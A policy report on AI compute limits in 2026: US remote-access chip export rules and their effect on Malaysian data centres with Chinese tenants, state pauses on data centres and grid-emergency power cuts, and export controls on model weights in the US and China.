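### The 90-day deadline for chips already in use

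Export law normally applies when goods move, but BIS also applies it to installed chips by treating a change in their use as a transfer within the country. The operator then needs a licence even if the chips stay where they are.

The rule is therefore a use restriction for data centres that were already providing a "significant" amount of computing power to covered companies, and a supply restriction for operators still planning a data centre. The 90 days that existing data centres have to get a licence are a wind-down period. BIS had been more lenient about installed chips earlier in 2026, when it said that genuine data-centre operators who otherwise followed the rules did not have to stop using them, according to ST&R's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*.

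The legal basis for the deadline is weaker than it appears. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not say which prohibition the new licence would lift and does not define "significant", although lawyers assume it means more than 12,000,000 TPP. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes the penalty for missing the deadline as "future export restrictions". On that reading, an operator that kept its tenant might not be ordered to disconnect it immediately, but could lose the ability to buy American chips. That threat would be enough for most operators, since they need replacement chips and expect to expand.

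BIS has already shown how it could carry out the threat. On 24 November it put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List, and Malaysia's investment ministry had operators told not to host them, lease them space or serve them, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). The seven companies did not get a 90-day period.

### A Malaysian data centre with one Chinese tenant

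Suppose a Malaysian company runs a data centre in Johor with 2,400 H100s. One tenant, the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese AI developer, rents 1,000 of them and runs a chatbot for users in South-East Asia and Europe. None of the other tenants has a Chinese owner. The 1,000 chips amount to about 15.8 million TPP, so the operator needs a licence to keep renting this tenant all 1,000.

From 19 November 2026, the chatbot's operator needs a licence to import advanced chips, but its users notice no change that day. A shipment already on its way can still enter without a licence if it arrives by 21 December, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026).

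The operator then has to establish who its tenant is. That may be simple when the contract names a subsidiary of a well-known company, but much harder when there is a reseller in between. Many Malaysian operators rent out only space and electricity to customers who bring their own servers, so they may not know who uses the chips. Confidentiality agreements also bind most of them, according to an analyst cited in The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). In late November, Malaysia's trade ministry had no details of operators' Chinese customers and was still asking Washington to clarify the rule.

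An operator that applies for a licence may not get an answer in time, because BIS can take up to 90 days over an application, which is as long as the whole wind-down period. BIS says it will consider each case individually but has not published the factors it will weigh, and it expects about a hundred more applications a year, according to ChinaTalk.

The operator can still comply without a licence by cutting the tenant to 757 H100s, which total 11.98 million TPP, and offering the other 243 to someone else. If each chip answers one request a second and users send 800 a second at the busiest time, the chatbot would turn away about 5% of requests at that time on 17 February. If the operator ended the lease instead, the chatbot would lose all its capacity in Johor. Its European users would suffer as much as any Chinese ones, because the rule counts chips by who rents them, regardless of where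 requests come from.

The developer could move the model to chips in China or to an American data centre, if it could find spare capacity. If it has published the weights, a non-Chinese company could also rent the same chips and offer the model to European users. That would seem to fall outside the rule as long as the company was not working for the developer or supplying Chinese companies.

The outcome would be different if the tenant used more than half of the data centre. BIS says its 2023 rules already prohibited such rentals, as Holland & Knight explains, and it tells companies that broke those rules to report themselves. The table compares tenants of several sizes.

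| H100s the tenant rents | H100s in the data centre | Tenant's TPP | Above the 2026 threshold? | More than half the compute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 2,400 | 11.1 million | No | No |
| 1,000 | 2,400 | 15.8 million | Yes | No |
| 1,500 | 2,400 | 23.7 million | Yes | Yes |
| 700 | 1,200 | 11.1 million | No | Yes |

In the last case, the operator is below the new threshold and might assume that it has nothing to do, but BIS would say that it has needed a licence all along. If the operator reports itself, it could reduce its penalty, but it would also draw attention to something a court might not consider a breach. Katten advises operators to speak to a lawyer first. Fines can be large. In February 2026 BIS fined Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, $252 million for unlicensed exports to China. This was the legal maximum, twice the value of the goods.

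BIS does not publish individual licence decisions, so outsiders will probably learn how strict it is from the companies involved.

### Evidence of shortages at Chinese developers

Estimates of the share of Chinese companies' AI compute that comes from rented chips range from about a fifth to nearly a third. ChinaTalk now estimates a fifth, about half its earlier figure. Before the new rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put the share at 24% by the end of 2026 and 31% a year later, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. An analyst at Hutong Research, an advisory firm, told The Straits Times it was about 30%. All of these figures are rough because smugglers and private companies that rent out chips don't publish accounts.

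Rented chips matter more for training than these shares suggest, because they tend to be in larger clusters than Chinese-made chips. ChinaTalk estimates that they supply a third of the compute that Chinese developers can use for their most advanced models, equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s. About 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites with links to Chinese tenants is at three sites in Johor, so BIS's decisions about those sites will largely determine how much rented compute Chinese developers lose under the rule.

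There is good evidence that the controls have slowed training. *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, a Wall Street Journal report published by Hindustan Times, says that engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, three of China's leading developers, blamed a lack of computing capacity for repeated delays to their work over the past year. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors in November that the new rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay the next versions of Tencent's models, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. Executives have reason to blame Washington for delays, but exaggerating the delays could alarm shareholders.

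Fernholz reports in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models* that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found traces of training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, in the published weights of models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group. BIS does not allow Blackwell chips to go to China, so the developers must have rented them abroad or obtained smuggled ones. The finding shows that the earlier controls did not stop some Chinese developers from using restricted chips. It also suggests that developers with a choice still preferred Nvidia's chips, despite their government's pressure to use Chinese ones.

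Chinese chipmakers cannot yet make up the difference. Huawei, which makes China's most powerful AI chips, plans to produce around 750,000 units of its latest chip this year, well short of demand, because US controls also keep the best chipmaking equipment out of China. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, is running at 98% of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek face waits of more than a year for the newest chips, an analyst told The Straits Times. DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei chips. If it succeeds, it would show that a leading model can now be trained without Nvidia chips.

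Users of Chinese services have run into shortages too. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers shortly after it released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and in October it apologised for limiting use of an updated version. Since mid-November DeepSeek has restricted the length of documents its chatbot accepts, while moving chips from serving users to training, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources. DeepSeek appears to have chosen to give current users a more limited service rather than delay its next model.

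It is harder to say how much of this rationing the export controls caused. Moonshot's limits came before the November rule, and DeepSeek's began before any existing tenant had to leave a data centre. American providers, who can buy as many Nvidia chips as they can afford and Nvidia can make, were also rationing their customers' use in 2026. Demand for a popular new model can exceed capacity in any country. But an American provider can order more chips and expect to receive them, whereas Moonshot has to look for chips that are smuggled, rented or Chinese. The controls probably make Chinese shortages worse and longer, even those that a surge in demand started.

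Chinese services have kept growing. Alibaba's revenue from AI cloud and computing services rose 53% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and its capital spending rose 60%. Four years of controls have not left Chinese developers far behind in model quality, since Epoch AI estimated the gap at about four months. The controls may have done more to limit how many people those models can serve.

### The first effects of the November rule

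The rule disrupted growth within days. At least two companies that build servers with Nvidia's chips suspended deliveries to South-East Asia, and bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for chips that would have served ByteDance. Alibaba said it might scale back its long-term plans for data centres. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers have delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Before the rule appeared, Oracle had cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after US officials raised concerns. These disruptions all affect capacity that companies were planning to add.

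The rule also makes it harder for Chinese companies to have their own chip designs manufactured abroad. ChinaTalk reports that TSMC and the South Korean manufacturer Samsung have begun to pause shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi. The phone makers are mostly not the rule's intended targets, and ChinaTalk expects BIS to approve most of their chips eventually. The pause could deprive ByteDance and Baidu of a substitute for Nvidia's chips just as chips become harder to rent.

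ChinaTalk's model estimates how much later Chinese developers will reach a given amount of frontier compute for training because of the rule. By ChinaTalk's estimate, each tenth of China's rented compute that the rule actually stops adds a little over a month of delay by the end of 2028. The rule would have to stop roughly half of that compute to cause the six-month delay in the article's title. The delay in AI capabilities would probably be shorter, because developers can learn from the leaders' published work or train their models on the outputs of stronger ones.

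SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to train more at home and run inference abroad. The threshold allows some inference abroad, since a small site can stay below it. But the largest services would need many such sites and have to keep them from counting as linked.

### The dispute over the controls

Supporters of export controls argue that computing power is the American advantage China finds hardest to copy. The historian Chris Miller, in *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem*, says privileged access to chips is one important reason American companies lead. The Wall Street Journal reports that China matches or beats the United States in engineering talent and energy but is at least ten years behind in making the best chips. On this view, it makes little sense to bar a company from buying a chip in Shanghai but let it rent the same chip in Johor, Malaysia.

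Supporters of the controls also point to what the most advanced models can now do. Huang maintains that Nvidia should be free to sell its older generations of chips to China. Sinocism's *Kim visit ends; PBoC on AI financing; Nvidia-gate* questions this, saying that models trained on Blackwell chips, which will soon no longer be the newest, led the US National Security Agency to warn of weaknesses in cryptography now in use. This argument mainly supports controlling training, and gives less reason for a threshold low enough to affect a chatbot.

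Opponents reply that renting was safer for the United States. Dylan Patel, who heads SemiAnalysis, supports tighter controls on chipmaking equipment but calls the Remote Access Security Act a mistake. A Chinese company that rents chips pays a foreign provider and never possesses them, so Washington can cut off its access in a crisis. The November rule weakens that leverage, because customers given 90 days' notice once will try not to depend on such a supplier again. The argument is strongest if China would otherwise have stayed dependent on foreign technology. Mike Kuiken, vice chair of a congressional commission on China, says Beijing has already decided to do without it.

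Both sides expect the controls to push China towards its own chips, but they disagree about how soon that will matter. Lau says all Chinese companies will eventually have to rely on domestic suppliers. Rui Ma of Tech Buzz China, a research firm, agrees that pressure could speed up the effort but expects it "to take a while". The United States gains most of the delay it wants if Huawei needs five more years to catch up, but much less if DeepSeek's V5 shows that Huawei's chips are good enough, in which case Nvidia also loses a market.

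Smuggling weakens the case for the controls but does not settle the question. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have reached China. Tom's Hardware converts that to between 1.5 and 2.1 million chips, depending on the type. McGuire thinks the five-country licence will help but will send smugglers to new countries, and he wants Washington to see every large purchase of AI chips, wherever the buyer is. As more chips are smuggled, more of the burden of the rules falls on companies that obey them, such as the Malaysian operator.

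Much also depends on whether Commerce enforces the rule. BIS unusually announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it, which suggests that Commerce was reluctant. Congress is considering the MATCH Act, a bill to press the Netherlands and Japan to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. President Trump is due to meet China's leader, Xi Jinping, in Miami, and *Sinocism* expects no significant Chinese retaliation before then.

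## Limits on building and powering data centres

An American company that can legally buy any chip still needs a building and electricity to run it. In July 2026 New York stopped issuing some permits for large data centres, and in August Texas stopped connecting them to its grid. Both are supply restrictions. Grid operators and the US Energy Department can also order operating sites to draw less power from the grid. An order interrupts a service only if the site has no other power source and cannot move or postpone its work.

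### New York's permit freeze

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62 on 14 July 2026. The order pauses discretionary permits from the state's environmental department for any data centre able to use 50 megawatts or more, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). Officials can refuse a discretionary permit on their own judgement. The pause also covers expansions of existing sites, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026).

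The freeze doesn't apply to applications that the department marked complete before 14 July, or to data centres used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or certain research. A developer that needs only local approvals can also keep building. The freeze lasts until the state finishes a study of data centres' effects on the grid, water, air and nearby communities. Hochul expects the study to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline.

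The order does not affect the more than 130 data centres already operating in New York. Four are "hyperscale", the very large centres that cloud companies build, and developers have applied for 39 more, according to Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale*. If a site takes two years to build, one due to receive its permit in autumn 2026 would have opened in late 2028. AI users would notice no effect before then, and perhaps none afterwards if the developer builds in another state. New York was never a main location for the industry. Virginia has more than 600 data centres and Texas about 500, according to Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026).

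A stricter bill, the Responsible Data Center Development Act, is on its way to Hochul. Both houses passed it on 4 June, by 44 votes to 16 and 102 to 39 (Best Law Firms, *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). It would pause permits for a year for sites of 20 megawatts or more, including any that developers have shrunk to 49 megawatts to avoid the executive order. Twenty megawatts is enough to power roughly 12,600 of Nvidia's H100 chips with their servers and cooling, and 50 megawatts about 31,600. The bill would also create separate electricity and water rates for large data centres and make them buy a rising share of renewable power (Casper, *New York Assembly Approves One Year Pause on Large Data Centers*, 2026). In early December, upstate residents and environmental groups were urging Hochul to sign it (Dalban, *New York Lawmakers Say the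 State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*, 2026).

Maine nearly imposed a moratorium before New York did. Its legislature approved an 18-month pause on new data centres above 20 megawatts, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April because lawmakers would not exempt a redevelopment project in the town of Jay. *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that Maine still ended tax incentives for data centres, and that 14 state legislatures have bills to restrict new sites.

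Cities and counties have acted faster than the states. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found that by August most states had at least one local government that had taken steps to pause construction, usually while officials wrote development standards. A pause in one county matters little to a company that can build in the next, but hundreds of different local rules add time and cost, and the company has to lobby each council separately.

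### Texas's freeze on grid connections

Texas paused two kinds of approval for data centres in 2026. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a grid connection. ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, responded the same day by halting approvals to switch on grid supply to data centres of 75 megawatts or more. On 21 September Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits to data centres. The regulator resumed issuing them on 16 November, but there was no public sign by 28 November that the grid pause had ended, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*.

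The grid pause can affect AI services much sooner than New York's permit freeze because it applies to buildings that are finished or nearly finished. A provider counting on a new Texas site for October could have installed its chips but had no grid power to run them.

ERCOT is due to report on the audit on 10 December, and the state's utility commission plans to discuss the findings a week later. Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who takes office in January and promised during the campaign to keep approvals paused until lawmakers pass new rules, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

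### What followed earlier pauses abroad

Dublin, Amsterdam and Singapore restricted new data centres before the current AI boom. In early 2022 Ireland's grid operator, EirGrid, indicated that it would offer no new connections to data centres around Dublin until about 2028. Sites with existing contracts kept expanding into their contracted capacity, and data centres' share of Ireland's metered electricity rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024. In December 2025 the Irish regulator reopened connections, on condition that new data centres provide generation or storage to match their demand.

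Amsterdam and neighbouring Haarlemmermeer stopped approving new data centres in July 2019. They resumed about a year later, with designated zones, efficiency standards and caps on total power use. In 2022 the Dutch government temporarily barred hyperscale data centres from most of the country.

Singapore restricted new data centres from 2019 until January 2022, then let companies compete for a small amount of capacity. In 2023 it chose four proposals totalling about 80 megawatts. Meanwhile, developers built data centres across the border in Johor, Malaysia, where Chinese companies now rent many of the chips covered by the November 2026 export rule.

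Governments ended these pauses on data centre construction by setting conditions for new sites. Ireland's experience shows that a construction freeze does not necessarily reduce electricity use quickly. Singapore's experience suggests that developers will build nearby if they can, so a freeze in one place may have little effect on the total supply of compute.

### Who loses power first

A grid operator must balance supply and demand from second to second. When power runs short, North American operators declare one of three levels of Energy Emergency Alert. At level 1, the operator is using every available power plant. At level 2, it calls on customers who have agreed to cut their use. At level 3, utilities may have to cut off customers who have not agreed to this, which engineers call shedding firm load.

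In Texas, the grid operator ERCOT monitors how much capacity can respond instantly if a power plant fails. When that falls below 3,000 megawatts, it can call on customers that it pays to cut their use within 10 or 30 minutes (Butler, 2026, *ERCOT Operations*). A voluntary scheme that would start earlier, at 3,100 megawatts, was still waiting for software in June. Forced cuts are the last step, and utilities usually rotate them among the local circuits that supply homes and small businesses. A large data centre typically connects directly to the high-voltage network, so a utility could black out neighbourhoods while the data centre kept running.

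The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, passed in 2025, requires utilities to have a procedure, and any necessary equipment, for cutting power to large customers that connect to the high-voltage network after 31 December 2025. Some critical industrial and gas sites are exempt.

Another provision covers customers seeking a new or larger connection for a site above 75 megawatts, if their backup generators can supply at least half the site's demand. Once ERCOT has used nearly all the reserves it can buy, it can have the utility tell these customers to start their generators or cut their use. The law also creates a voluntary scheme that pays sites of at least 75 megawatts to cut their use, with at least 24 hours' notice.

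Much of this has not yet been put into practice. In June 2026 ERCOT was still building the software to send the instructions, and the first version was to cover only data centres that share a grid connection with an existing power plant. In October ERCOT (2026) held a workshop on draft rules for other data centres.

Conditions for sites that share a power plant's connection are further along. The utility commission had approved two such arrangements by May, according to ERCOT's *Trending Topic Grid Reliability Data Centers Net Metering Arrangements* (2026). In July the commission approved another, for a 260-megawatt AI data centre beside a wind farm. Utility Dive reports that the site must be able to cut its entire load within 30 minutes in a grid emergency, if necessary by opening a circuit breaker. ERCOT should give an hour's notice when it can. Developer Crusoe and the intended operator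 argued that taking the whole site off the grid was disproportionate, but the commission rejected their argument.

### Federal emergency orders

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act separately lets the Energy Department order emergency changes to how companies generate and deliver electricity. The department used this authority several times in 2026 to give grid operators access to data centres' backup generators.

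On 24 January, during Winter Storm Fern, the Department of Energy authorised ERCOT to make data centres and other large customers run their generators. ERCOT could do so only as a last resort, just before or during a level 3 alert, according to the department's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026). Two days later, the department issued similar orders for the Carolinas and for PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states, including Virginia, which has a huge cluster of data centres. PJM received further orders in May, June, July and October.

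Under these orders, a data centre keeps running but switches from the grid to its own generators, freeing grid power for other customers. Operators can run the generators for as long as the emergency requires, without the usual limits on emissions and noise, according to Bisnow's *US lets grids tap data centers for power*. Texas's law gives no such exemption, so a site that has used up the generator hours its air permit allows might have to cut its load unless the federal government intervenes.

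Press reports have sometimes made the orders sound more drastic than they were. One order let PJM tell data centres to switch to backup power if conditions became bad enough (The Energy Mag, *DOE Lets PJM Tap AI Data Center Backup Power During Heat Wave*, 2026). But Nilsen (2026), in *Energy Dept. directs data centers to use backup generators during heat wave*, wrote that Energy Secretary Chris Wright had "directed" them to switch at the end of June.

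There is little evidence that data centres have run their backup generators under these orders. Bisnow reports that neither ERCOT nor PJM asked them to do so in January. When the department issued its May order, it noted that backup generation had been used in February. The American Public Power Association (2026) says this happened during a cold spell in Florida, but its account does not establish that data centres took part. The notices for PJM's later orders show that permission was given in advance, but not that PJM used it.

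PJM's region may still lack a permanent rule that cuts power to data centres first in a shortage. *Federal Regulators Block Data-center Power Restrictions as Grid Faces Blackout Emergency* (Kyrylenko, 2026) reports that in October federal regulators rejected a plan to make data centres bear more of the burden in shortages.

| Measure | Sites covered | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
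| New York permit pause | New or expanding sites of 50 MW or more | In force |
| Texas connection pause | Sites of 75 MW or more awaiting power | No public sign that it has ended |
| Texas backup-or-cut orders | Sites above 75 MW with new or larger connections and enough backup | Rules still in draft in October |
| Texas conditions on shared connections | Sites drawing on an existing power plant | Imposed on individual sites |
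| Federal backup orders | Large sites in the region named | Issued repeatedly; not used on data centres in Texas or PJM in January |

### A 100-megawatt site told to cut 30%

Suppose a data centre is drawing 100 megawatts, enough for about 63,000 H100s. It uses 60 megawatts to answer users and 40 to train a new model. It can answer 1,000 requests a second, and users send 800 a second at the busiest time. On a hot afternoon the grid operator tells it to cut its use by 30% for six hours. It must therefore do without 180 megawatt-hours of grid electricity:

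$$30\ \text{MW} \times 6\ \text{h} = 180\ \text{MWh}$$

This example assumes, for simplicity, that power use falls in proportion to the number of chips switched off. If the operator switches off 30% of the chips in each group, the site can answer 700 requests a second and must refuse 100 of the 800 that arrive each second at peak, or 12.5%. If demand stayed at its peak for the full six hours, about 2.2 million requests would fail. In practice, the operator has several ways to avoid these failures.

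The site can supply the missing 30 megawatts from its backup generators without users noticing. The generators would burn roughly 49,000 litres of diesel, at about 0.27 litres per kilowatt-hour. Any site subject to Texas's backup-or-cut rule has, by definition, generators for at least half its demand, so it could cover a 30% cut entirely if the generators start and its air permit allows them to run.

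The operator can instead send the extra 100 requests a second to a site in another region. If that site is the same size and equally busy, it has room for 200. The longer journey adds at most a fraction of a second. The second site must already have the model loaded, and it has to reprocess long conversations whose intermediate results were stored at the first. The main risk is that both sites are in the same heat wave. If the second site also has to cut 30%, it will be 100 requests a second short itself and can't help.

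The operator can cut all 30 megawatts from training and leave every chip that serves users running. Large training runs usually need all their chips to work in step, so the cut would probably stop the run completely. The developer would lose six hours plus any work done since it last saved the model. With hourly saves, that is at most seven hours, or about 0.3% of a 90-day run.

| Response | Requests refused at the busiest time | Main cost |
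|---|---|---|
| Switch off 30% of all chips | 100 of 800 | Failed requests and slower training |
| Run generators | None | About 49,000 litres of diesel |
| Use a second site on an unaffected grid | None | Spare capacity there, and slower training |
| Use a second site under the same order | 100 of 800 at each site | Failed requests and slower training |
| Pause training | None | Up to seven hours of training |

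A 2025 trial in Phoenix provides some evidence that AI sites can do this. The start-up Emerald AI cut the power use of 256 Nvidia chips by a quarter for three hours, mostly by slowing or delaying work that could wait. The cluster was tiny compared with a 100-megawatt site, but the methods are the same.

Pausing training is enough only when the site has to cut part of its power use. If it had to leave the grid completely, as the 260-megawatt site in Texas might, it would need enough generators to run everything or somewhere to send all 800 requests. The second site could take only 200, so without those generators the other 600 would fail. Chris Talley, co-founder of the energy firm GridTracker, told Utility Dive that the Texas conditions in effect require full backup capacity, though he called that an untested assumption. A longer emergency would also be harder to manage, because generators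 need refuelling and a training run cannot stay paused for weeks without delaying the next model.

### Bills, water and reliability

The reason politicians most often give for restricting data centres is the cost of electricity. When a large new customer needs new power lines and substations, a utility may spread the cost over everyone's bills. Hochul's order states that ordinary New Yorkers should not pay for these upgrades. Nilsen reports that demand from data centres has already raised prices sharply in some states in PJM's region.

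Reliability is the main concern in Texas. By August, the grid operator ERCOT had requests to connect more than 474 gigawatts of new demand, over five times its record peak, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). About 90% of that was for data centres.

That figure is much higher than what developers will build, because they often apply in several places for one project. In September ERCOT excluded 373 projects, totalling 302 gigawatts, from its first group study. It provisionally put 66 gigawatts in its top tier. That is still more than companies have publicly planned for AI data centres worldwide by 2030, and much of it may therefore never be built. The audit could help Texas by removing speculative projects, whatever it finds about the real ones.

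Water use matters most where droughts are frequent. Abbott's audit covers how much water each project will use, where the water will come from and how the project will cool its chips. Cooling systems that evaporate less water often need more electricity, so a state that presses developers to save water may add to the strain on its grid.

The industry argues that pauses drive investment away. Digital Realty, which runs data centres, told Reuters that New York's one-year pause was the wrong approach and would push projects to other states. Opponents also called the order job-killing, according to WAMC's *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026). Singapore's experience supports the claim that pauses drive investment away. But Hochul's supporters could reply that when a project moves elsewhere, its demand for power and water moves too.

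Other companies have been more conciliatory. The head of NTT Global Data Centers said that operators needed to explain their local effects better. *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards* (Patel, 2026) reports that a growing group of operators in Texas has committed to the governor's standards. They have good reason to cooperate, because paying for grid upgrades or accepting a few hours of power cuts a year costs much less than leaving a finished building full of chips without power. Texas is now considering a standard contract that would make large customers pay the full cost of the facilities that connect them to the grid, and comments close on 14 December.

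## Controls on model weights that can be copied

A control on model weights has to take effect before the weights spread, because anyone who holds the file can copy it in minutes and no government can recall the copies. A data centre, by contrast, stays in one place, and a grid operator can disconnect it. The United States adopted a control on weights in January 2025 but never enforced it. China proposed one in October 2026.

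### Copying a model and running it

Kimi K2.6's weights take up about 500 gigabytes. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, one data centre could send them to another in less than seven minutes. The sender would still have the original, and the copy would work just as well. An inspector who finds a smuggled copy can't tell how many others exist. Chips are easier to control because someone has to ship each one, customs officers and inspectors can seize them, and they eventually fail and need replacing.

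A single leak can be enough to make controls on a model's weights ineffective. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began giving approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, someone posted them online. Meta asked websites to take them down, but copies kept circulating. The reporter Tony Peng, quoted in Tech Policy Press, says that people share published weights worldwide within minutes and that an American ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers.

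Anyone who receives a copy of a model's weights still needs chips to run it. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so Kimi K2.6 needs at least seven for its weights alone, and in practice a standard server of eight. Together, the eight chips have a total processing performance (TPP) of about 127,000, roughly 1% of the 12,000,000 threshold in the November 2026 rule. Limits on large clusters therefore do little to stop a small company or laboratory from running a copied model, but they matter far more to a company that wants to offer it to millions of people.

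### The encryption disputes of the 1990s

The closest precedent is the American attempt to control encryption software, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996 the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, so exporting it required a licence from the State Department. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free email encryption program called PGP, along with its source code. Copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without bringing charges.

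The rules also treated the same code differently depending on the medium. In 1994 the State Department let the engineer Philip Karn export a book containing encryption code, but refused permission for a floppy disk with the same code. PGP's supporters took advantage of this by publishing the program's source code as books, shipping them to Europe, and having volunteers scan the pages and rebuild the software.

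Two court cases considered whether the licensing rules violated the right to free speech. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court in California ruled two to one that the government could not require a mathematician to get a licence before publishing encryption source code. The ruling never became a binding precedent, because the court withdrew it to rehear the case before more judges, and the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), an appeals court in Ohio held that the First Amendment protects source code. It sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the new rules were lawful, and said that judges should also consider what the code can do when weighing the government's interest in regulating it.

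From January 2000, the Commerce Department let people publish encryption source code online without a licence if they told the government where to find it. In 2021, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the notice requirement for software that uses standard encryption methods. More generally, US export rules do not cover software and technology lawfully published for anyone to use. BIS followed this policy when it left open-weight models out of its 2025 control, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025).

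The legal precedent may not protect model weights as well as it protects source code. The judges in both cases relied on the fact that programmers read source code to exchange ideas. Nobody can read a model's weights that way, because there can be a trillion of them. The California judges also expressly left open whether their reasoning applied to software in a form that only machines use. A future administration could change BIS's policy on published models and test the question in court.

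One good programmer could write an encryption program, so foreigners could easily produce their own, but training a leading model takes thousands of chips, and a government can watch the few organisations that have them. The government therefore has a much better chance of acting before publication than officials had with PGP, though after publication its position is about the same as theirs was.

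### The American control of January 2025

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last week, added classification 4E091 to BIS's list of controlled items. It covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations (additions and multiplications), a number BIS used as a rough measure of a model's ability. The threshold was about double what the most advanced models of the time had needed, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), so the control affected no existing model.

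An exporter needed a licence to send these weights to any country. BIS exempted companies with headquarters in the United States or 18 allied countries and places, including Germany, Japan and Taiwan, if they stored the weights securely and outside arms-embargoed countries such as China. Its default was to refuse a licence for anyone else. An American developer could have put a copy in Amazon's data centre in Brazil, but would probably not have got permission to give one to an Indian company. The Indian company could still have used the model over the internet, because BIS did not then regard remote use as an export.

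The control also applied to models trained abroad. Under a new foreign direct product rule, BIS treated a closed model above the threshold as subject to US law if its developer had trained it on chips under US export controls. If France's Mistral had trained such a model on Nvidia chips near Paris, it would have needed US permission to send the weights to a bank in Mumbai. Few developers could have trained a model that large without controlled chips.

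BIS also expected cloud companies to help prevent unlicensed exports. A local subsidiary of a company from outside the allied countries might rent chips, train a model above the threshold and send the weights to its parent. BIS told cloud companies to treat this as a warning sign and ask whether the customer planned to export the model. If so, the cloud company had to apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one.

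Open-weight models were exempt, but a closed model built on one came under the control if its developer had added more than 2.5 × 10^25 training operations or more than 25% of the total, whichever was higher. For example, a company that started from an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations could have added 4 × 10^25 of its own and kept the result private without needing a licence to export it. If it had added 10^26 instead, it would have needed one.

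BIS also meant to release closed models from the control once open models had caught up, but two law firms described the test differently. Hogan Lovells wrote that the rule exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model. Perkins Coie wrote that it exempted closed models trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best open-weight model. The two descriptions can give different results when an open model performs well with relatively little training compute. If a Chinese developer published an open model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations, and it outperformed a closed American model trained with 10 times as many, the American model would be exempt under Hogan Lovells' description but still controlled under Perkins Coie's.

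No company ever had to follow these rules. They were due to bind exporters from 15 May 2025, but Commerce announced two days earlier that it would rescind them, according to Pillsbury, a law firm. Until BIS removed the text, companies had to judge the risk of ignoring it themselves. In July 2026 BIS acknowledged in a published rule that it was not enforcing the chip controls, but that rule did not mention weights, as the National Law Review pointed out.

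The uncertainty ended on 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Holland & Knight explain that this removed 4E091 and the foreign direct product rule for weights. BIS kept the worldwide reach of its equivalent rule for chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

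BIS can still restrict closed weights by sending the developer an is-informed letter or by attaching conditions to chip licences. Its January 2026 rule on H200 sales to China, for example, requires cloud companies that receive the chips to promise not to transfer the weights of models trained on them.

### China's Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. The ministries would ban exports of six of the AI technologies and require licences for the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

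A developer would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three conditions:

- its training took at least 10^26 operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights;
- it is among the world's 10 best on a public ranking.

The core technology includes the weights, important intermediate versions saved during training, source code, and methods for training the model or running it faster.

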